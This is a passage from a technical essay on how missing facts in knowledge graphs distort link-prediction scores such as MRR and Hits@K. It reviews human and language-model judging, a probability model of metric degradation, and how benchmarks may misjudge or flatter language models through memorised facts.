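The order of the models changed less under macro-averaging than under micro-averaging. With the full pool, τ between the old and new orders was 0.41 higher for macro MRR than for micro MRR, and the same gap for Hits@10 was 0.14. Macro-averages were also more stable when Zhou and colleagues discarded test triples at random. With a fifth of the FB15k-237 test set removed, τ with the full test set was about 0.8 for micro MRR and mostly above 0.95 for the macro measures. On the judged set, the two kinds of average were almost equally stable.

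Macro MRR did better than micro MRR, with a τ of about 0.18 compared with −0.23, but roughly 32 of the 78 pairs of models still swapped order. Because macro MRR counts each question once, it also gives more weight to relations with one answer and doesn't measure whether a model can find more than one of the places in the United States. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both averages and judging a pool of answers where possible.

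Judging takes a lot of work. The 12,599 triples that the students looked up came from 5% of one benchmark's test set, so at the same rate the whole set would require judging about 250,000 triples, each at least twice. Other sources of labels take less work, but each has its own errors.

### Later versions of the same graph

As people edit a graph, they fill some of its gaps, so predictions can be checked against a later version. Galárraga and colleagues checked AMIE's predictions against the next release of YAGO. In *Inferring Missing Entity Type Instances for Knowledge Base Completion*, Neelakantan and Chang (2015) predicted missing types, such as the fact that a certain person is an author. They trained on Freebase as it stood on 3 September 2013 and tested on the types that editors had added by 1 June 2014.

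The usual held-out triples may be easier to predict than facts that nobody has recorded yet. That is a good reason to test instead on facts that editors added later, which were really missing at the time of training.

Some of the added facts might have become true only after the earlier data was collected. If a singer won her first award in 2014, no model could have predicted it from 2013 data. Neelakantan and Chang looked at 25 people whom Freebase had newly labeled as award winners, and all 25 had won an award before September 2013.

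The later version supplies new true triples but no false ones. Neelakantan and Chang counted every type absent from the 2014 version as wrong, so they still made the closed-world assumption. Their model predicted that Jean Metellus was an author, which his Freebase description supports, but the newest version still lacked the fact when they wrote the paper. They therefore also had people judge a small set of predictions. Editors also add what interests them, so a test built on their additions will favor popular subjects, and a graph that has shut down, like Freebase, gets no later versions.

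### Language models as judges

A language model with a search engine can check a triple much as a graduate student would, at a fraction of the cost. The reliability of its labels depends on what it is checking.

One way to measure a judge's errors is to give it triples whose truth is already known. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested an automated judge that compares triples with retrieved text. The judge confirmed 91.5% of 7,479 triples taken from Wikipedia. It accepted only 2.2% of control triples, which were made by replacing the last element of such triples with one from another entity's triple. It confirmed 56% of triples taken from the wider web, and most of the failures there occurred because it didn't find the supporting passage or because the triples were noisy. The judge's typical error is therefore to reject a true triple.

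The share of triples a judge marks false depends heavily on what it does when it finds no evidence. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compared three judges that could answer true, plausible, implausible or false. All three called between 76% and 84% of triples true, but they differed on the rest. Llama-4-Scout, which searched with fixed queries, called 19.9% of triples false and none plausible. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, called 1.7% and 1.4% false and marked most of the triples they did not call true as plausible. Llama-4-Scout seems to have treated missing evidence as evidence of falsehood, which is the closed-world assumption that a judge is supposed to remove. People who checked samples of the triples by hand put the true share at 90% or more, higher than any of the three judges did.

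Made-up false triples are also easier to spot than a good model's mistakes, which tend to be plausible. *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on CoDEx-M, a benchmark with plausible triples verified as false. Excluding the 6% to 10% of triples on which each judge was uncertain, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on true and on false triples) was 88.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 87.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

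A judge with 89% balanced accuracy can still accept more false answers than true ones, because most answers in a pool are false. If 80 of 1,000 top-ranked answers are true, the share that Zhou and colleagues found, a judge that is right 89% of the time on both true and false answers accepts 71 of the true ones and 101 of the 920 false ones. Requiring all three judges to agree with high confidence raises balanced accuracy to 94.7%, and the same 1,000 answers would yield about 76 correct acceptances and 49 mistaken ones. However, the panel gave no verdict on a third of the triples.

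Shihab and colleagues then showed the panel 4,000 unobserved triples from five graphs, including FB15k-237 and WN18RR. It reached a verdict on 2,216 of them and accepted 354, or 16%. The candidates came from several sources:

| Source of the unobserved triples | Share accepted as true |
|---|---|
| Random, but with entities of a suitable type | 5.2% |
| Ranked high by RotatE but not by BLADE | 15.7% |
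| Ranked high by BLADE but not by RotatE | 23.8% |

A panel with a 5% error rate would accept about 5% of random triples even if none were true, so the 5.2% figure is not evidence of missing facts. The figures for RotatE and BLADE, the researchers' own model, are well above that level. Subtracting the expected errors leaves roughly 12% for RotatE and 21% for BLADE. This fits the expectation that missing facts gather near the top of a good model's ranking.

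I would not lean heavily on these numbers.

For every judge and for the panel, the audit on CoDEx-M lists exactly as many uncertain verdicts for true triples as for false ones, which is very unlikely in a real run. Shihab and colleagues also trained BLADE with hints from a language model, so the judges may favor its answers for reasons other than whether they are true.

Other tests of language-model judges have been less encouraging. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested several models on 13,530 facts from three graphs and concluded that they were not yet stable or reliable enough for real use. Retrieved web pages helped only in some cases, and majority votes did not consistently beat single models. Many of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for the strongest current ones.

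### Do missing facts hurt all models alike?

Benchmarks would understate how good models are but still rank them correctly if missing facts lowered every model's score by the same amount. The Freebase sample gives some evidence of this. In the version with direct links, the fuller filter raised all four models' MRR by about 0.04, and their order didn't change. However, Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues created the gaps in that sample by deleting triples at random. Editors and extraction programs don't omit facts at random, and a model that is good at finding the facts they tend to overlook will lose more than other models.

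Judging the pool by hand raised the share of top-ten answers counted as true by 6.7 percentage points for model L and 5.5 for model A. Among the answers that the language-model panel checked, BLADE's were true more often than RotatE's, although that comparison has the weaknesses already described. Even the same number of missing facts can lower models' MRR by different amounts, because the loss is largest for a model that would otherwise have ranked the test answer first.

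The defence works where a query has one answer. For one-to-one relations, the order of Zhou and colleagues' 13 models did not change after judging (τ = 1). For many-to-many relations, such as those between people and their professions, τ on MRR was −0.33 for head queries and −0.13 for tail queries. The changed test set and the pool's bias account for some of that, so these figures probably overstate the effect of missing facts alone.

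The defence also depends on how far apart the models are. TransE led the Freebase sample by 0.04 in MRR and kept that lead under the fuller filter. Zhou and colleagues' models were much closer together. After judging, 12.5% of the fourth-place model's top-ten answers were true, compared with 11.5% for the last-place model.

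## Why can missing facts make a stronger model score lower?

BetaE scored an MRR of 0.2 on the 1956 Olympics query because it ranked four unrecorded sports above swimming and sailing. A model that recognised only swimming and sailing would score a perfect 1 after filtering, even though BetaE recognises eight sports.

Yang and colleagues, who found the example, asked whether this could happen to average scores over a whole test set. To answer, they built a small probability model and checked it on an artificial graph with no missing facts.

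### How a correct answer lowers the score

The analysis needs three quantities:

- N is the number of true answers to a query that are not in the training set. The benchmark records some of them as test answers and lacks the others.
- β is the probability that any one of these answers is missing from the benchmark.
- ℓ is the model's strength, meaning the probability that it recognises any one of these answers as true.

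Yang and colleagues also assume an idealised model that sorts all entities into "true" and "false" groups, never puts a false entity in the "true" group, and orders each group at random. At first, they assume the model is equally likely to recognise a fact whether or not it is missing.

Now follow one test answer. With probability 1 − ℓ the model fails to recognise it, and it lands somewhere among thousands of false entities, where its reciprocal rank is close to zero. Otherwise it lands in the top group. Filtering removes the other test answers from that group but leaves the missing ones. If the group contains m missing answers, the test answer is equally likely to take any place from 1 to m + 1. Its expected reciprocal rank is then

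(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m + 1)) / (m + 1).

This is 1 if m is 0, 0.75 if m is 1, and about 0.27 if m is 10. Every missing fact that the model gets right adds one to m. A stronger model therefore recognises the test answer more often but also ranks it among more correct competitors, and the two effects largely cancel out.

Yang and colleagues set N to 43 in their worked example, assuming that 1% of FB15k-237's roughly 14,500 entities answer a typical query and that 30% of those answers lie outside the training set. With β = 0.35, about 28 of the 43 answers are test answers and 15 are missing. A perfect model ranks all 43 above every wrong answer. Filtering removes the other test answers from the ranking but leaves the 15 missing ones, so each test answer can take any of the top 16 places. Its average reciprocal rank is therefore only about 0.21, out of a maximum of 1.

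### A score that flattens as models improve

Averaging over the possible numbers of missing answers leads to an approximation for the expected score:

MRR ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from approximating the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... For ℓ = 0.7 in the worked example, the numerator is −0.357 − 1.050 + 3.807 + 0.577 = 2.977, the denominator is 0.35 × 44 = 15.4, and the result is 0.193. The table gives the results for other strengths, with Hits@10 calculated from the matching formula.

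| Strength ℓ | Missing answers in the top group, on average | Average reciprocal rank of a recognised test answer | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 12.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

MRR is the product of the first and third columns. Raising strength from 0.7 to 0.8 increases MRR by less than 0.01, and raising it from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 increases MRR by about 0.045. Yang and colleagues call this metric degradation. The slope of MRR against strength is roughly 1 / [ℓβ(N + 1)], so each improvement adds less to the score than the one before, and the curve is flatter when more facts are missing. If the graph were complete, the score would rise in step with strength.

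Hits@K flattens in the same way. Its slope with respect to strength is the probability that the model recognises fewer than K missing answers to the query, so the score hardly changes once a model routinely recognises more than K of them. In the extreme case, Hits@1, the score is about 0.065 for all four models in the table, because doubling the strength doubles the chance of recognising the test answer but halves its chance of ranking first among the recognised answers. Hits@10 still separates weak models from good ones, but it rises by only about 0.02 between a model of strength 0.8 and a perfect model.

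The approximation for MRR holds if N is large and neither β nor ℓ is small. It was very close to the simulated average when β was at least 0.2 and ℓ was above 0.3. At the values in the worked example, its error is below 0.001, so the flattening comes from the assumptions and not from the approximation. This does not show whether the assumptions describe actual benchmarks.

When the curve merely flattens, the stronger model still scores higher on average, though only slightly. Models can end up in the wrong order in two ways, and Yang and colleagues call the result metric inconsistency in both cases.

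### Reordering by chance

The score on a query varies by chance with which answers are missing and where the test answers fall among the recognised ones. In the worked example, the MRR of a single query has a variance of 0.0074, or a standard deviation of about 0.086. This is about ten times the 0.009 gap between a model of strength 0.7 and one of strength 0.8.

Averaging over many queries shrinks the luck but leaves the gap. With 100 queries, the weaker of these two models would score at least as high as the stronger one about 24% of the time, and with 500 queries about 6% of the time. To keep the probability of a wrong verdict below p, the number of queries has to be at least

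2 × [βℓ(N + 1)z]² × V / (Δℓ)²,

where V is the variance for one query, Δℓ is the gap in strength, and z depends on p (1.645 for 5%, 1.282 for 10%). Because the gap is squared, telling apart two models that are five times closer takes 25 times as many queries.

The required numbers that Yang and colleagues print for an error rate of 5% don't follow from the formula. With the printed inputs, the numerator over (Δℓ)² should be 4.65, but the paper has 2.85, which is close to what the formula gives for an error rate of 10%. The published conference version also has 2.85.

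| Gap in strength | Queries needed, as printed for 5% | Recomputed for 5% | Recomputed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,140 | about 1,860 | about 1,130 |
| 0.01 | 28,500 | about 46,500 | about 28,200 |

The correction makes the problem somewhat worse but doesn't change its nature. *Neural Methods for Logical Reasoning Over Knowledge Graphs* (2022) lists 22,812 single-relation test queries for FB15k-237. By the recomputed figure, that is enough to separate models whose strengths differ by about 0.014, or an MRR gap of about 0.0013 in the worked example. Most differences that researchers care about are larger, but not all. Moon and colleagues measured 0.3146 for ComplEx and 0.3140 for RotatE on this benchmark, using a score almost identical to MRR.

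The formula probably overstates how often chance reverses a ranking, because it treats the two models' scores as independent, as if each had its own test set. In practice both models answer the same queries with the same missing facts, so some of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. Chance alone should therefore rarely reverse a clear lead on a full-sized benchmark. It matters more for small samples, such as the 5% of FB15k-237 on which Zhou and colleagues compared their 13 models.

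### Reordering that more queries cannot cure

So far we have assumed that a model recognises missing facts as easily as recorded ones. If it does not, a stronger model can have a lower expected score than a weaker one, and adding more queries will not fix this.

Yang and colleagues describe this with a correlation coefficient ρ between two events: that a fact is missing and that the model recognises it. If ρ is positive, the model's correct answers fall disproportionately on missing facts. Its overall strength ℓ then splits into a recognition rate for missing facts and a lower one for test answers:

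- for missing facts, ℓ₁ = ℓ + ρ√(ℓ(1 − ℓ)(1 − β)/β)
- for test answers, ℓ₂ = ℓ − ρ√(ℓ(1 − ℓ)β/(1 − β))

The approximation for the score becomes

MRR ≈ (ℓ₂/ℓ₁) × [ln ℓ₁ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)].

Three invented models, again with β = 0.35 and N = 43, show how large this effect can be. Their correlations are within the range Yang and colleagues simulated, from −0.1 to 0.2.

| Model | Strength ℓ | Correlation ρ | Missing facts recognised | Test answers recognised | MRR |
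|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 91% | 74% | 0.17 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.19 |
| R | 0.7 | −0.1 | 64% | 73% | 0.22 |

P recognises both missing facts and test answers better than Q, but it scores lower. The benchmark counts most of its extra correct answers as wrong, and they push down the test answers it gets right. An uncorrelated model with a strength of only 0.5 would get the same score as P. R is no stronger than Q but scores about as well as a perfect uncorrelated model. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected MRR falls as ρ rises, as long as the model recognises a reasonable number of missing answers per query.

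Peking University's *How does the open-world assumption of knowledge graphs affect model evaluation?* (2022), a summary of the work for general readers, describes the result as a bias in favour of models with negative correlation. If every model had the same correlation ρ, all the scores would shift together and the bias would do no harm, but it reorders models whose errors fall in different places.

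Yang and colleagues give two reasons why ρ might be negative. First, missing facts may cluster around certain entities. The training set then also contains less about those entities, so models do worse on the queries with the most missing facts. Second, someone may already have used a model to fill in the graph. The facts still missing are then the ones that kind of model cannot find, so the benchmark will favour models of the same kind.

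The first reason looks plausible for real graphs. Several of the gap-finding methods that Razniewski and colleagues review assume that gaps depend on the subject. One assumes that nothing is missing for an entity whose Wikipedia page exceeds a certain length. Moon and colleagues found that RotatE and the rule-based model RNNLogic were both much more accurate on frequently mentioned entities and relations than on rare ones. If obscure entities have more gaps and models are worse at them, most models trained on the graph alone have a negative ρ, and the more a model depends on popular entities, the more MRR overstates its performance. Nobody has measured ρ for real models on a real benchmark, because that would require a list of the missing facts.

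ρ can be positive only if the model is good at predicting facts the graph's builders overlooked. The most obvious candidate is a language model, which may have read about those facts.

### A family tree with nothing missing

To test this, Yang and colleagues needed a graph whose missing facts they knew. No real graph meets that requirement, so they generated one. They made 20 family trees of about 300 people each, three layers deep. Starting from the parent–child links, they used a logical reasoning program to derive every other relation, such as sister and nephew. The resulting graph has 6,004 entities, 23 relations and 192,532 facts. It is complete because the program can deduce every fact that holds.

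The experiment went as follows:

1. They deleted facts at random and kept 95%, 85%, 75% or 65% of them.
2. They used 70% of the kept facts for training and the rest for testing. The share of missing facts among the answers outside the training set is therefore higher than the share deleted. With 75% of facts kept, 53% of those answers were missing.
3. They discarded queries with fewer than ten answers in the complete graph and drew 500 test queries for each of the four levels.
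4. They trained four kinds of model (RotatE, its variant pRotatE, ComplEx and BetaE) with different settings, 18 in all. TransE was among the models that could not fit the graph, so they left it out.
5. During training, they scored each model repeatedly, once against all the true answers and once against the kept ones only. The first score stands for the model's real strength, and the second is what a benchmark would report.

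Plotting the reported scores against the real ones gave curves shaped much like the predicted logarithm. They rose quickly and then flattened, more strongly when more facts were missing. The scale needed to plot the reported scores shrank from 0.6 when 95% of facts remained to 0.3 when 65% did, although the real scores of the best models were close to 1.

Yang and colleagues highlight one pair of models, pRotatE and RotatE, with 75% of facts kept. Judging by the coordinates on their plot, one version of pRotatE had a real MRR of about 0.54, measured against all the true answers, and a reported MRR of about 0.28, measured against only the kept ones. Versions of RotatE with real MRRs between 0.54 and 0.63 had reported MRRs between 0.25 and 0.28. A benchmark would have ranked all of these RotatE versions below the pRotatE version, even though their real MRRs were higher by up to about 0.09.

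This shows that a reversal of that size can happen with ordinary models and not only in equations. It is weaker evidence of how often reversals happen, because Yang and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration and do not count how many of the possible pairs flipped. The many versions of RotatE on the flipped stretch of the curve are not separate confirmations either, since all of them were tested on the same 500 queries with the same deletions. But Moon and colleagues reran the test in 2026 with ten settings of RotatE and ComplEx and also saw the order change.

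In a second run, Yang and colleagues tested correlation by letting the predictions of one ComplEx model, rather than chance, determine which facts stayed in the test set and which went missing. They then scored the other models on this test set. The models' curves lay further apart than with random deletion, so models of more widely differing strength could get the same reported score. Because the exact values of ρ were not available, the run supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts but not its size.

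"Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption" attributes the problem to how heavily MRR and Hits@K weight the top few ranks, where a single missing fact lowers the score most. In its family-tree experiment, metrics that fall off more gradually with rank, such as log-MRR and p-MRR, had a more nearly linear relationship with the model's true strength.

### How far the theory carries over to real benchmarks

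The worked example cannot describe a typical FB15k-237 query. With β = 0.35 and N = 43, even a perfect model scores only 0.22, yet Moon and colleagues measured 0.353 for TuckER, an imperfect embedding model. Either far fewer than 35% of the answers are missing or, more likely, most queries have far fewer than 43 answers. Even with 20 answers per query, a perfect model would reach only 0.36.

The recorded data also support this. *Neural Methods for Logical Reasoning Over Knowledge Graphs* reports that test queries about one relation on FB15k-237 have 1.7 answers on average, while queries that chain two relations, such as the birthplaces of everyone who won a certain prize, have 17.3. If 35% of the answers are missing, 1.7 recorded answers correspond to about 2.6 true ones. Yang and colleagues justify a large N by citing test queries with dozens or hundreds of answers, but those queries come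 from the work that introduced BetaE, a model built for chained queries. Ordinary link prediction mostly uses simpler queries.

The theory hardly applies to queries with a single true answer, and Yang and colleagues explicitly assume more than one. If the only true answer is the test answer, no missing fact can rank above it. The score then equals the recognition rate, so a model of strength 0.7 scores 0.7 and a perfect model scores 1. The logarithmic approximation breaks down here and would give the first model 0.38. Calculating the score separately for each number of answers, under the same assumptions and with β = 0.35, shows how the flattening sets in as that number grows.

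| True answers outside the training set | MRR at ℓ = 0.7 | MRR at ℓ = 0.8 | MRR at ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 43 (from the approximation) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With two answers, the score still rises almost in step with strength. With ten, it rises about a third as fast, and with 43 it barely changes. Fewer single-answer queries are also needed to tell two models apart. Their scores are noisier, since each is close to either 0 or 1, but the gap between the models stays at its full size. By the same reasoning as before, about 450 single-answer queries would be enough to separate strengths of 0.70 and 0.75 at a 5% error rate, a quarter of the number needed with 43-answer queries.

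Judging by relation type, about 15% of test queries in FB15k-237 and 33% in WN18RR have a single answer. These estimates use the classification in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020), which counts a relation as "one" in a given direction if it averages fewer than 1.5 recorded answers. Of the 20,466 test triples in FB15k-237, 192 belong to one-to-one relations, 1,293 to one-to-many, 4,285 to many-to-one and 14,696 to many-to-many. Each triple gives two queries. Both count as single-answer queries if the relation is one-to-one, and one does if it is one-to-many or many-to-one, which makes 5,962 of 40,932 queries. These shares are probably too low, because many queries about many-to-many relations will also have only one answer. But some relations may appear to have one answer only because the graph lacks the others.

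Queries with one answer can dominate a comparison even when they are a small share of the total. Suppose 15% of queries have one answer and 85% have 43. A model that improves from 0.7 to 0.8 gains 0.10 on the first group and 0.009 on the second, so two thirds of its total gain comes from the 15%. Missing facts then mostly make the other queries uninformative, and the order of the models largely depends on queries that missing facts cannot affect. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that hand-checking left the order of their models unchanged on one-to-one relations but scrambled it on many-to-many ones.

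The most alarming figures about incompleteness matter less for the same reason. Freebase lacks a birthplace for 71% of its people, twice the β in the worked example, but those gaps can lower scores only on queries that ask who was born in a given city.

The theory's other weak point is its idealised classifier. In the theory, only missing answers can rank above a recognised test answer, so removing them from the list would put every recognised answer first. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues came close to testing this on real data when they scored a Freebase sample twice, once with a fuller filter. The sample's gaps were random, as the theory assumes, but the fuller filter hardly raised Hits@1. If that result is roughly right, most test answers that missed first place did so because false entities ranked above them. A missing fact lowers MRR much less when several false answers already rank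 above the test answer.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that treating completion as true-or-false classification may be too idealised, and that a family tree, with its rich rules and simple relations, differs from a graph like Freebase. They also widened the difference by removing queries with fewer than ten answers, on which MRR works best. So the theory probably overstates the damage for current models on ordinary link prediction. It fits best where queries have many answers and models make few mistakes. As models improve and rank fewer false entities near the top, missing facts will make up a larger share of the entities ranked above the test answers, and the theory will describe the models' scores more closely.

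## Do these benchmarks measure language models fairly?

Embedding models learn only from a graph's training triples, while a language model also brings knowledge from the text it was trained on. Some of that knowledge is missing from the graph, so the benchmark is likely to count more of a language model's correct answers as wrong. In the theory of Yang, Lin and Zhang, such a model has a higher correlation ρ, which lowers its score.

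Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*, illustrate the problem with the query (England, contains, ?). A language model's top three answers are Lancashire, Suffolk and Sunderland, in that order. All three are in England, but the benchmark's only correct answer is Pontefract, a Yorkshire town, which the model ranks 14th. The model therefore gets a reciprocal rank of 1/14 and misses on Hits@10. At the time, language models trailed the best embedding models by about 20% on Hits@10, and Lv and colleagues suspected that the scoring partly explained the gap.

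### What changed when people checked the top answers

To find out, they built two data sets. Wiki27K comes from Wikidata and has 27,122 prominent entities and 62 relations. FB15K-237-N is FB15k-237 without the relations that run through Freebase's extra nodes, which leaves 13,104 entities and 93 relations. They then introduced a score called CR@1:

1. Draw 200 triples from the test set and blank one entity in each.
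2. Let every model fill the blank with its top-ranked entity.
3. Mix the answers of all the models, so that the judges cannot tell which model gave which answer.
4. Have three students judge each triple and discuss any disagreements.
5. Report the share of each model's 200 answers that are correct.

Hits@1 counts a top answer as correct only if the benchmark lists it, so the gap between the two scores shows roughly how many correct answers are marked wrong under the closed-world assumption.

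Lv and colleagues tested six embedding models and three systems built on language models. KG-BERT feeds the names in a triple to BERT, an early language model from Google, and trains it to classify the triple as true or false. LP-RP-RR extends KG-BERT by training it on several tasks at once. PKGC, their own system, first turns the triple into a sentence such as "Lebron James plays for Lakers" and can add a definition of each entity. All figures are percentages.

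| Model | Wiki27K Hits@1 | Wiki27K CR@1 | FB15K-237-N Hits@1 | FB15K-237-N CR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 3.2 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 42.0 |
| TransC | 12.4 | 20.0 | 12.9 | 44.0 |
| ConvE | 16.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 48.5 |
| WWV | 15.7 | 22.5 | 13.7 | 40.5 |
| TuckER | 18.3 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 51.0 |
| RotatE | 12.3 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 53.0 |
| KG-BERT | 11.9 | 35.5 | 13.9 | 47.5 |
| LP-RP-RR | 13.8 | 38.0 | 15.5 | 52.5 |
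| PKGC | 18.9 | 44.0 | 23.2 | 58.5 |
| PKGC with definitions | 23.0 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 62.5 |

On Wiki27K, KG-BERT is well behind TuckER on Hits@1 and slightly ahead on CR@1. The CR@1 lead is weak evidence, because 35.5% against 33.0% is a difference of only five answers out of 200, which could easily be luck. On FB15K-237-N, KG-BERT is behind TuckER on both measures. PKGC without definitions gives stronger evidence that Hits@1 underrates language models. It is almost level with TuckER on Hits@1 on both data sets, but people judged more of its answers correct, by 11 percentage points on Wiki27K and 7.5 on FB15K-237-N.

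The pattern is similar when scores are averaged over each family of models. On Wiki27K, the average score rises from Hits@1 to CR@1 by about 11 points for the embedding models and about 24 for the language models. On FB15K-237-N, the rises are about 30 and 36 points. So the closed-world assumption lowered the language models' scores much more than the embedding models' on Wiki27K, but only a little more on FB15K-237-N.

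### Thirty percent of what?

Lv and colleagues write that on average more than 30% of the negatives in link prediction are really true, against about 5% in triple classification. These are shares of different things. The 5% is a share of the false triples that a program generated for the classification test. The 30% fits the share of top-ranked answers marked wrong that were in fact correct, which can be estimated from the table as

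(CR@1 − Hits@1) / (1 − Hits@1).

For TuckER on Wiki27K, this share is (0.330 − 0.183) / (1 − 0.183), or 18%, and for KG-BERT it is 27%. Averaged over all the systems, it is about 20% on Wiki27K, 40% on FB15K-237-N and 30% overall. This does not mean that 30% of all the triples treated as false are missing facts, because most of those triples are nonsense that no good model ranks first.

The two figures differ because a program picks the negatives in one test and the model picks them in the other. The 30% is also much higher than the 8% that Zhou and colleagues' judges found among unrecorded answers in the top ten, because a model's first answer is the most likely to be a missing fact.

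Few negatives were mislabeled, so replacing them with human-verified ones had little effect on triple classification. KG-BERT's accuracy on Wiki27K fell from 83.7% to 82.4%, and PKGC with definitions stayed at 90.0%. RotatE was an exception, falling from 72.3% to 64.0% and from first to last among the six embedding models.

### How far to trust CR@1

Lv and colleagues designed both CR@1 and PKGC, the system that scores highest on it. Mixing the answers before judging guards against favoritism, and PKGC with definitions also leads on Hits@1, so its win doesn't depend on the new score. A bigger concern is that they computed Hits@1 on the whole test set but CR@1 on only 200 triples, so part of each gap between the two scores may come from the choice of triples. They also don't say whether they removed known training answers before taking each model's top answer. If they didn't, some of the facts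 that seemed to be missing from the graph were already in it.

CR@1 evaluates only the first answer. For England, a model that lists one correct town followed by wrong answers scores as well as a model that lists twenty correct towns.

The comparison also does not test language models on their own. KG-BERT would need nearly a month to score every candidate for one data set, so the language models only reordered the 30 entities that TuckER ranked highest. They could not recover a correct answer that TuckER ranked 31st or lower. CR@1 may therefore understate a language model's knowledge, but the language models also benefited because TuckER had already removed most of the bad candidates.

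### Has the model already seen the answers?

Knowledge from text can also make a score misleadingly high. Using text to fill a graph is legitimate, but test triples are recorded facts about prominent entities, and these facts probably appear in text more often than the ones a graph lacks. A model that has memorized them will do better on the test than on the facts that are actually missing.

Lv and colleagues looked for this effect by counting, for each triple in FB15K-237-N's classification test, how many Wikipedia sentences mention both entities. They used a version of PKGC built on BERT, which was trained mainly on Wikipedia, so the count roughly measures how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. PKGC's accuracy rose with the number of sentences, while that of ConvE and TuckER stayed flat or fell slightly. PKGC also beat both of them on triples with no such sentence, which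 Lv and colleagues take as a sign that it can infer facts that were not in its training data.

That is reasonable, but a sentence that mentions two entities may not state the fact that links them, and a page can split a fact across two sentences or use another name for an entity. The group with no sentences therefore probably contains some facts that BERT had seen. Another of their results points to memory. PKGC was more accurate with the smaller version of BERT than with the matching version of RoBERTa, a later model trained on more varied text (80.9% against 77.0% on FB15K-237-N).

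Today's language models can recall far more facts than earlier ones. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled over 98% of the tested facts about well-known entities when the question named the entity, but did much worse when the name was hidden. FB15k-237 covers well-documented entities, so a frontier model has probably memorised many of its test facts.

Models have also memorised parts of the graphs. Wikidata gives every entity a code, such as Q7186 for Marie Curie. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), researchers gave models the information needed to write database queries but replaced the real codes with anonymous ones. Several models wrote the real codes anyway, which they could only have known from training. *DuetGraph* (2025) applied a method for detecting training text to the small BERT model behind SimKGC, a completion system that compares entity descriptions.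 The model appeared to have memorised over 70% of the entity descriptions in WN18RR. This is a warning sign, but it concerns the descriptions, not the test triples that link the entities.

Comparisons across sentence types support the same conclusion. In *ConceptFormer* (2025), Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 ranked the right entity first for 39.3% of sentences from Wikipedia and 4.1% of artificially written ones. The gap is probably due to memorised wording, although artificial sentences may also be harder for other reasons.

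None of these studies measures how much memory adds to a link prediction score, and the obvious remedies only partly work. Shihab and colleagues replaced entity names with meaningless tokens in the prompts for the language model that helped train their system. This lowered performance more than removing the entity descriptions did, so the names supplied much of the useful information. But they point out that no such test can erase what a model has already learned. Testing on facts newer than the model is cleaner. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) does this for a related task, extracting facts from text, by comparing a system's results on facts dated 2026 and 2022. Models pretrained on many graphs raise a similar concern, since *SEMMA* (2025) found that 30 of 54 test data sets shared triples with the training graphs.

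### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Large language models now lead the standard benchmarks. The figures below come from *GS-Quant* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026). CoLE combines a graph model with a small language model, and DIFT and GS-Quant both fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Model | FB15k-237 MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@1 | FB15k-237 Hits@10 | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@1 | WN18RR Hits@10 |
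|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.241 | 0.533 | 0.476 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.266 | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.443 | 0.526 |
| CoLE | 0.389 | 0.294 | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.538 | 0.701 |
| DIFT | 0.439 | 0.364 | 0.586 | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.708 |
| GS-Quant | 0.455 | 0.386 | 0.592 | 0.635 | 0.594 | 0.712 |

Other recent systems are in the same range. ReaLM has a reported MRR of 0.467 on FB15k-237, and *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) reports 0.621 on WN18RR.

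These language models choose from a shortlist of answers rather than searching the graph. In GS-Quant, CoLE supplies the shortlist and the language model picks one entity, which moves to first place while the others keep their order. GS-Quant therefore beats CoLE by 9 points on Hits@1 on FB15k-237 but by only 2 on Hits@10. Scores also depend heavily on the shortlist. SSQR, a similar system, reported an MRR of 0.459 on FB15k-237, but Xie and colleagues got 0.428 when they reran it with the same shortlists and base model as GS-Quant.

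The gain over CoLE also does not seem to come mainly from remembered text. GS-Quant gives the language model a short code for each entity, which a separate program computes from the graph and from the entity's name and description. On FB15k-237, the language model raised CoLE's MRR from 0.389 to only 0.404 without these codes, but to 0.455 with them. Other language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.419 and 0.452. If the gain came mainly from factual memory, larger models should have gained more. But the test is indirect, because the codes are partly computed from text and CoLE also uses a language model.

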